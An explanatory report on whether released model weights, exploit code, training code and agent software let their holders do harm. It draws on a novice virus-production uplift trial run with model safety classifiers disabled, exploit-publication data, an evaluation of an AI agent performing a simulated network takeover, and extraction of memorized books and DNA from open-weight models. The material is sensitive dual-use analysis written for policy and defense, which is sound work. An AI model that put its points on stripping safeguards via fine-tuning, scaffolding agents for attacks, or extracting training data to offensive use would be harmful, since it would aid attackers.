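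The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Staff gave them goals but no instructions or help, apart from safety training and a short course on using language models. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

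The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, all but one were reached by a larger share of the model group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight disadvantage as well as a substantial benefit.

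The trial was too small to settle whether the models helped, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers or forecasters expected. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

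### Why the novices failed

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Examples include keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because video can show these things better than text. However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, the task that seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge.

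The models also often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up question. Using the models more didn't help with growing cells, the only task for which the researchers could test this.

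Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A 2026 model recommended the correct ones.

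How long the comprehension step will remain an obstacle depends on why novices failed. Better text won't help them much if they lacked practice, but if they couldn't recognize wrong advice, a model that makes fewer mistakes removes the obstacle without the novices learning anything. The reanalysis shows that failure to recognize wrong advice caused at least some of the trouble. However, it compared the quality of advice, and better advice may still not be enough for a beginner who has to carry it out.

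The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but two facts suggest that the result roughly applies to weight files of the same period. First, the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests or answers, were switched off, and a model running on a private computer has no such screening either. Second, James Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of the models available to participants, on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

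The trial may also understate what weights allow. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune them on biological data, which none of the participants could do. By late 2026, both closed and open-weight models were well ahead of those in the trial.

### Where a person still has to understand something

The clearest step that still requires comprehension is deciding what to do next in a long physical project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent received the records that the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. These were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

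The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. In biology, then, a weight file probably helps people with some training most, since they can notice when a plan is going wrong and ask about it. Even trained scientists, though they use AI a great deal, get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall (2026) describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

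The strongest models can now find a software flaw and write the exploit for it, the two steps that used to take the most expertise. The user still has to know roughly what to ask for and what to do with the access the exploit gives them. Someone generating images needs to understand almost nothing beyond their own request.

Understanding is only part of what an attacker needs. James Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A weight file can substitute for much of the first two, but it doesn't provide a laboratory. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and about 94 percent still did not complete the core tasks.

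## Exploit programs, training code and agent software

Code was the first common capability artifact, meaning a file that lets its holder do something by running it. People could download harmful code long before they could download a trained model, and the best-documented dangerous kind is the exploit. Security researchers have argued for at least two decades about who should publish exploits and when. They have also collected data on what attackers do after publication, and nobody yet has comparably detailed data for model weights.

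### Advisories, demonstrations and working exploits

When a software company fixes a flaw, it usually publishes an advisory that names the product, the affected versions and the severity. Most such flaws also get an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Attackers who have only the advisory still have to find the flaw in the program, work out how to trigger it, and write and test code that does so. Each step requires understanding, and few people can manage all of them.

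A working exploit removes those steps, so its user needs only a target and enough computer skill to run a program. In terms of the Goldilocks zone, an advisory mainly helps people who were already close to being able to attack, while a working exploit also helps far less capable people.

Most published exploit code lies between the two. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Some said that a program that merely crashes the faulty software counts as a proof of concept. One accepted only "automated code that anyone can run and get the same results". Another described an ideal tool in which the user types in a network address and gains complete control of the machine.

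Even experts often can't get published demonstrations to work. For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), Dang, Li and colleagues collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 platforms. About 68 percent relied on code, and the rest gave text to type or steps to follow. The reports typically lacked about 30 percent of the components the researchers considered essential, such as details of the system to run the test on. Eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 flaws from the reports and succeeded directly with only 42, or 28 percent.

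People who run such code without reading it also put themselves at risk. In *Beyond the Surface*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022) studied malicious proofs of concept on the code-sharing website GitHub. They point out that nothing guarantees that a program posted there does what it is supposed to do. An unskilled attacker would have trouble noticing if it did something else.

### How exploit code affects attacks

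Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, but they use those with public exploit code far more often. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. They checked four security companies' records to see which flaws attackers had used within twelve months.

| Flaws | Number | Share that attackers used |
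|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| Flaws with a published proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| Flaws with an exploit built into a toolkit | 283 | 37.1% |

The toolkits in the last row are collections such as Metasploit, in which the user picks an exploit from a library instead of assembling one. The rate rises with the completeness of the code, as expected if more complete code lets more people attack.

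Some of this difference arises because exploit writers and attackers both prefer popular software. Jacobs and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an attack while holding the others constant. The factors included the software's vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references to it. The coefficient for a published proof of concept was 1.50, meaning the odds of an attack were about 4.5 times as high (*e*^1.50). For an exploit in a toolkit, the coefficient was 2.00, meaning the odds were about 7.4 times as high.

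These are still correlations. The data include whether exploit code existed but not whether it appeared before the first attack, and someone may write a proof of concept because attacks have already begun. Attackers also exploit flaws without public code. Judging by the figures, about 60 percent of the flaws they used had no published proof of concept in the database the researchers searched.

Timing gives somewhat better evidence. For Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), the Cyentia Institute analyzed almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and repair data from nearly 500 organizations. Attackers used about 20 percent of the flaws with exploit code and under 3 percent of those without it. One third of the flaws they used had public code, and these accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organizations.

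When exploit code came out before the patch (the software update that fixes the flaw), attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when it came out afterwards. The analysts concluded that early release helps attackers. Organizations did not repair their systems sooner when the code came first, taking about 63 days on average, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Detection rules also appeared more slowly, which suggested to the analysts that early code was not just helping security companies detect attacks that were already happening.

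That conclusion is plausible, but neither test rules out that researchers release code early for flaws already attracting attackers. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The 98-day figure also depends on the length of the study, because the gap between the two groups kept widening.

Text alone can also make attacks start sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers announced publicly right away with flaws that they first reported privately. Their data came from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms, as they explained in the LSE Business Review. Immediate public disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that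 disclosure also speeds up defenses. They didn't compare flaws with and without a published exploit, so their results can't separate the effect of code from the effect of an advisory.

A recent natural experiment suggests that publishing more security advisories does not necessarily lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to other large non-Chinese firms, likely because the model found flaws that attackers hadn't discovered and the companies published fixes along with them. The study covers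 only the first few months, and attackers may still exploit these flaws where users are slow to install the fixes.

Mosk treats public exploit code as the supply of attack technology and actual attacks as its use, and describes the two as only loosely linked. In his data on flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, about 4.6 percent of the Glasswing companies' flaws had public exploit code by October 2026, almost the same as the 4.8 percent for the thousands of vendors he didn't group separately, from Samsung to the developers of website plugins. But attackers had used 2.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' flaws and only 1.5 percent of those other vendors'. For more than half of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers had used, the attacks had begun by the day of disclosure, before most people could have learned of the flaw from an advisory.

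Mistaking the publication of an exploit for its use can badly distort measurements of attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found that 40 percent of the attack records in its first measurement were dates on which someone had published an exploit. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

Exploit code helps defenders too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns public proof-of-concept exploits into rules for spotting attacks in a computer's activity logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, a proof of concept written in Python had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. A defender who could convert the code automatically would have had a rule about three weeks sooner.

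Based on these studies, publishing exploit code probably brings attacks forward and lets more people attack, especially when no patch exists. It is much less certain how much of the difference the code itself causes, because no one has randomly chosen which flaws have their exploits published.

### GitHub's 2021 rules

The largest dispute over publishing exploit code in recent years began with Microsoft Exchange, which companies use to run their email. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in it. Hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*. The following week, independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns,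 took it down within hours.

Jang didn't object to the removal. He said he had wanted to warn people to patch their servers, and that his code needed some changes before it would work. Three other researchers confirmed that it worked once adjusted. The code was therefore something between a description and a finished tool, and people disagreed about which to treat it as.

CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* quotes security analysts who disagree about publishing exploits. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can give organizations an incentive to install a patch. Other analysts replied that small organizations may lack the resources to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should study exploits privately and publish advice on defense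 instead.

GitHub then tried to write a general rule. In April 2021, its chief security officer proposed forbidding "actively harmful content" while welcoming "at-rest code in support of security research" (Hanley, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, 2021). SecurityWeek reported that many security researchers disliked the draft. The final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), was more permissive. It explicitly allowed code with both good and bad uses, and GitHub promised to assume that people who posted such code meant well.

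The GitHub policy now prohibits using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by hosting components that malicious software downloads. If attackers widely abuse a piece of research code in this way, GitHub may restrict access to that copy, but it doesn't try to remove every copy of the code. It usually restricts access by requiring people to log in, and removes the code only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where possible, and code owners can appeal.

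The rule depends on what people are doing with a file, so the same code can be acceptable one week and restricted the next. A login requirement fits this rule because it can stop malicious software from fetching the code automatically, but it barely inconveniences a person who wants to read or copy it. GitHub also considers where code is hosted. It describes npm, its registry of ready-made software packages, as a platform mainly for installing and running code rather than for research, so an exploit there looks more like a tool and less like a publication.

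This approach suits a site that can't examine everything people upload. In his Leiden master's thesis, Robin The (2026) counted more than 93,000 GitHub repositories in 2024 that referred to known flaws. The approach also suits exploits because most become less useful as people install patches, so a temporary restriction can cover the most dangerous period, but no patch can make downloaded model weights useless in this way.

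The developers Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed have their own informal rules, many of which also depend on time. One publishes only after users have had several months to patch, and another withholds finished attack tools for a year or two. A third stopped this kind of work after a full exploit reached the wrong people and affected several organizations. Others see exploits as neutral tools, like knives, and hold the user responsible.

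### Inference code and training code

The code that accompanies AI models varies in the same way, but its holder often lacks money or weights rather than understanding. Inference code requires the least reading, but it does nothing without a model's weights, and the same program can run both harmless and dangerous models. Several organizations already publish such programs, so withholding one more would rarely stop anybody, because people who wanted one would almost certainly get it elsewhere, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession".

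Training code looks more dangerous because it can produce a new model, but only after a training run that few people can afford. A common approximation for the arithmetic in that run is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights that the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from two stages. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

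For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would need about 500 years. A thousand such processors would take six months and, at two dollars per processor-hour, cost nearly $9 million, even if the run worked the first time. Writing a thousand-token answer with the finished model takes about 45 billion times less arithmetic than training it.

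Someone without that money can mainly just read the training code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the early case of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team designed to write fake news so that researchers could study defenses against it. The team published the code for building the model and its dataset, but for several months researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions of the weights.

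The cost argument fails for small models. GPT-2 was small enough for two master's students to replicate, and for a model of that size the training code is much closer to a working tool. The argument also fails for fine-tuning, because the expensive training has already been done by the time the weights are public. A fine-tuning program is useless to someone who has no model, but it can let them change what a downloaded model will do. Unchanged training code can therefore become more dangerous when someone else releases weights.

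Shevlane and Dafoe add that publishing a method without practical tools still often leads to further work that makes the method easier to apply. For example, someone reads about the method, writes a program that implements it and shares the program, so the next person can use the method without understanding it as well.

### Agent software and fixed weights

Agent software needs no training run, and its files are tiny compared with a model's weights. Its developer must know which tools the model needs, how to divide up the task and how to tell whether a step has worked, but its users don't have to.

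The software can change what a model achieves without changing its weights because it lets the model try something, see what happened and try again. Suppose that a task has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If it has to go straight through without correcting anything, its chance of finishing is

0.9³² ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

Now suppose that the software checks each step and allows up to three attempts. The chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 percent, and the chance of finishing becomes

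0.999³² ≈ 0.97, or 97 percent.

This calculation assumes that the check is always right, that a failed attempt does no lasting damage and that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Real tasks often break all three assumptions, so actual gains will usually be smaller. The check matters most, so agent software should help more with exploits, which a computer can test, than with laboratory work.

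Current models fall short of this ideal. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had them carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

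Without agent software, a person would have to enter each of the model's commands by hand and copy the results back to it. The software therefore accounts for much of the difference between a model that can describe an attack and one that can carry it out.

But the institute's test compared two models, and doesn't show how either would have done with better or worse software. The same is true of the scores Mosk cites from ExploitBench, a US government test of exploit writing, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a later public model, scored 38.1. To measure what the software contributes, researchers would have to keep the weights fixed and change only the software. It's clear from how agents work that better software helps, but these results don't show how much.

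The most relevant example is the agent software that Anthropic's researchers wrote so that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into an exploit without human help. The model's weights were closed. If they had been public, anyone could have written such software, and everyone who had downloaded the model could have used it.

Someone can publish agent software months after a model's weights, so a model that seemed harmless in its developer's tests may later do things the developer never saw. Software written for one model often also works with a better model released later, and its users then gain new abilities by replacing the weights file.

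Agent software is also easier to read than most tools because it typically includes instructions to the model in ordinary language. These may explain how to approach a task and what to check, and a person can learn from them too. If they contained an expert's method for attacking a particular kind of system, publishing the software would spread that knowledge even to people who never ran it.

### From text to tool

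Code can be closer to text or to a tool, depending on how much its holder must add to use it. Someone reading a security advisory must still do nearly all the work of building an exploit, while someone with an exploit from a toolkit may need only a target. Training code for a large model requires very expensive computing, and agent software requires model weights, which may be free to download. Courts have had trouble classifying source code partly because programmers can read most of it as well as run it.

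A file's place on this scale can change after publication. A patch, for example, is meant to protect people, but a skilled reader can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out what the flaw was. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with patches on GitHub and found that for 97.1 percent of them, the fix was public before the flaw was officially disclosed, with a median gap of 18 days. During that time the patch was mostly useful to experts. *PoCEvolve* also presents a method for having AI write proofs of concept from patches, which would let people use a patch without comparing the versions themselves.

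The incomplete reports that Dang and colleagues studied have also become much easier to turn into working tools, though the reports themselves have not changed. The researchers could reproduce 78.7 percent of the flaws, up from 28 percent, after they combined information from several sources and used language models to fill in missing details and diagnose errors.

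## Weights as data hazards

Some weight files fit Bostrom's definition of a data hazard well, since they are specific data that let their holders do harm. The holders can use the weights even though nobody can read the numbers. Hardly anyone reads a pathogen's genome either, and that is Bostrom's own example. Someone can use a synthesizer to build the DNA without understanding the sequence, just as someone can run a model without understanding its weights.

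### The 1918 influenza genome

The best-known precedent is the influenza virus that killed around 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. No live sample survived, but Jeffery Taubenberger's group at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology pieced the genome together from preserved lung tissue and the body of a victim buried in frozen ground in Alaska. In October 2005, the group published the last three of the eight gene segments in *Nature*. The same week, Terrence Tumpey of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and his colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used the sequence to rebuild the virus, which killed mice within days. Anyone could download the sequence from GenBank, a public database.

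The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had reviewed the work beforehand and supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy disagreed, arguing in the New York Times that publishing the genome was more dangerous than publishing precise designs for an atomic bomb.

The genome is tiny. It has about 13,500 letters, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

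13,500 × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,400 bytes

The virus's genome contains about as much data as a page of text. Rebuilding the virus still takes considerable laboratory skill, so people do have to understand something, but only after the machine has processed the sequence. The same is true of a weight file whose output is a laboratory procedure. If the genome counts as a data hazard even though nobody has to understand the letters, it would be inconsistent to exclude weights because nobody understands the numbers.

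The comparison is also weaker because everyone in the 2005 dispute knew that the file contained the genome of one virus and knew what someone could make with it. People can't say the same about a weight file unless they know what specific information it holds.

### How much information weights can hold

A weight file takes up far less space than the text its developer trained it on, so it can't contain all of that text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it can contain. They treat memorization as a kind of compression. If having the model makes it possible to describe a piece of data in fewer bits, the model holds some information about that data:

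memorized bits = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *w*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to describe the data *X*, and *H*(*X* | *w*) is the number still needed by someone who has the weights *w*.

With ordinary text, this calculation mixes what Morris and colleagues call generalization and unintended memorization. Through generalization, a model that has learned English makes any English text easier to compress, including text its developer never used. Unintended memorization is information about the particular dataset. In their example, a model that correctly answers a question about 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or may be able to do the arithmetic.

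To rule out generalization, researchers trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token held 11 bits and each string held 704. As the researchers added more strings, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights memorized at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 strings.

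Across all the models, the limit on memorization was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space held no memorized data.

Other researchers have found different limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, based on the 3.6-bit estimate and an earlier one of about 2 bits, which came from made-up facts rather than random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but had its models memorize random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for one kind of model and task rather than a constant. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most about 20 million weights, so applying it to one with billions is an extrapolation.

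For a model with 8 billion weights, the estimate gives:

8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. The model could hold about 0.006 percent of that text. Morris and colleagues put the same tokens at about 7 terabytes, which would make the share 0.05 percent. Either way, the model must lose nearly all the detail in its training text.

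If the model spread its capacity evenly, it would have about 0.002 bits for each token. A novel of 100,000 tokens would get 24 bytes, enough for a few words. Morris and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments with real text. Once they removed duplicates and made the dataset large enough, their models could complete passages from the training text no more often than passages that were not in it.

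But 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than a million genomes the size of the 1918 influenza virus's. Whether a model contains a particular dangerous document therefore depends on how unevenly it memorizes, which is hard to infer from its total capacity.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Memorization turns out to be very uneven. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. To get this number, they multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to each correct token:

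*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

This product is usually very small. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 percent chance, it would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 percent. They repeated the calculation for passages starting every ten characters, through to the end of the book.

The table shows how much of two books falls within passages that a model would reproduce at least one percent of the time.

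| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The training data for all three models included Books3, but only the two Llama models had memorized much of *Harry Potter*, and none had memorized much of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and when Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

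Two checks make it unlikely that these were lucky guesses. Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after training ended. For one of these novels, every passage had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of appearing, apart from standard material like the copyright notice.

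These tests measure extraction, which means getting a model to output its training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from memorization, which is a property of the weights. A model may have memorized text that nobody has managed to extract. Fine-tuning can bring out some of this text. Cooper's co-authors fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of New York Times articles.

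Memorization is also easy to overestimate. Cooper criticizes the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of a book. The paper prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt, generated about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and counted every match of five words or more. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can easily arise by chance or come from the prompt. Cooper still accepts the longest matches, of hundreds of words, as real extraction.

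These results show that a weight file can contain a complete document, and such a file is a data hazard whenever the document is. But the books that models memorize best seem to be popular ones, which probably appear many times in the training text. If the same is true of dangerous documents, models will mostly memorize those that an attacker could easily find with a search engine, and extracting them would add little to the risk.

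The exception is a model trained on private material. If a laboratory repeatedly fine-tuned a model on unpublished results and then released the weights, an outsider might be able to extract data available nowhere else.

### DNA sequences from a genomic model

Researchers have also extracted training data from a model that generates DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. Its training data contain more than 8.8 trillion letters from public sources.

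The researchers gave the model 300 or 500 letters of DNA and had it generate 5,000 more, up to 30 times for each starting sequence. If at least eight of these continuations were nearly identical, they treated the group as a sign of memorization. They compared the groups with a separate part of the training data only afterwards. The detection method doesn't require access to the weights or the training data, so it would also work on a model available only through an online service.

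The target across 304 runs was about 2.7 million continuations, or nearly 14 billion letters. The runs produced 888 groups, 85 of which were at least 99 percent identical to a stretch of at least 500 letters in the training data. The longest match covered all 5,000 letters.

A matching DNA sequence is weaker evidence than a matching passage from a novel, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA and many genomes contain repetitive sections that are easy to predict. After discarding repetitive sequences and those that matched more than one training record, the researchers had 22 cases left, from 14 regions of DNA. They then excluded cases in which the attacker's collection contained a very similar sequence, which left 11 cases under one threshold and four, from two regions, under a stricter one.

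Mao and colleagues have shown that a genomic model can reproduce long sequences from its training data, but the evidence for pure memorization is limited. The main experiments covered only plasmids (small DNA molecules found mostly in bacteria) and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data, so an attacker couldn't extract the 1918 influenza genome from this model in the same way. That genome is already public in GenBank, which is an easier source than a model.

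Evo 2 is more worrying as a source of new sequences than of memorized ones. Its users can generate DNA that isn't in any database, and a memorization test would score this output as a failed extraction.

### Court rulings on whether a model contains its training works

Courts have also had to decide whether weights contain specific works, because copyright law gives authors control over copies. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

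GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because its models could reproduce lyrics by GEMA's members. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorizing the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and so was showing them to a user, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*.

The court reasoned much as extraction researchers do. According to PwC's *LG München*, it found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have produced by chance. The probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100 percent, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The lyrics existed in OpenAI's model only as probability values spread across many parameters, but the law firm CMS writes that the court considered this irrelevant because the model could still produce recognizable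 lyrics when prompted.

German law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception didn't cover lyrics that remained in the finished model. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched "reproduction" too far by applying it to memorization that was only a side effect of training. The judgment was not yet final when Meese described it.

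The same court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs in dispute. The court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard some of the original data, but an MP3 file still contains the song.

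In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court had to decide whether distributing the model in the UK brought an "infringing copy" into the country (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On November 4, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it did not, finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman 2025). Training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but they held only the patterns and features that the model had learned.

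The two courts had different evidence. The Munich court saw a language model reproduce specific lyrics. In London, according to the legal publisher Chambers, Getty itself acknowledged that the weights did not store its photographs, so the judge didn't have to weigh evidence of extraction. Her finding doesn't show that image models never memorize. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted training images from models of the same general type. Because memorization varies so much from one work to another, both courts could be right about the works they considered.

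Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's highest court may also rule on AI and copyright soon. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers. But a developer could be liable for a model's answers whether or not the weights count as a copy.

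If the Munich court's test applied to dangerous information, a weight file would contain a weapon recipe whenever a user could get a recognizable version out of it. That is a sensible test for a data hazard, but exact wording matters more for copyright than for safety. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so a model that explains a novel's plot in new words may not infringe it, while a nerve agent recipe is just as dangerous when reworded. Tests that look for exact passages can therefore miss a hazard, even when the dangerous facts came from a single document.

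### Biosecurity Data Levels

The data hazard discussed so far is a document or sequence that someone might extract from the weights. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) focus more on the abilities an AI model might gain by training on the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to those abilities.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
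|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of concern | Most biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Genome sequences and protein structures |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Measurements of which species and tissues a virus can infect |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Sequences with notes on what each part does |
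| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Measurements from variants with enhanced abilities |

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend no restrictions on Level 0 data. For the most hazardous data, they recommend trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers can analyze data without taking them away. Researchers could also train models there but not export the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, and the system would need protection against training-data extraction. The proposal therefore treats those weights as hazardous because of their training data.

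This ranking differs greatly from one based on what a person could do with the data directly. The plain sequence of the 1918 flu virus would fall in level 1 because it is an ordinary viral genome, even though scientists used it to rebuild a virus that killed millions. A large table of how mutations affect a virus's proteins could fall in level 3 or 4, even if it contained no instructions for making anything. Most people would learn little from reading it, but a model could use it to predict the effects of untested mutations.

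The controls would apply only to newly created data, so the 1918 genome would be exempt in any case. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a major outbreak, because public health agencies need to share it quickly.

The framework assumes that a model's abilities closely match its training data. Some evidence from biology supports this, since models trained without data on certain viruses do worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce and spread, without the measurements that levels 2 to 4 cover. If models can generalize this well from sequences, the levels would need revising. The framework presents the levels as hypotheses for further testing.

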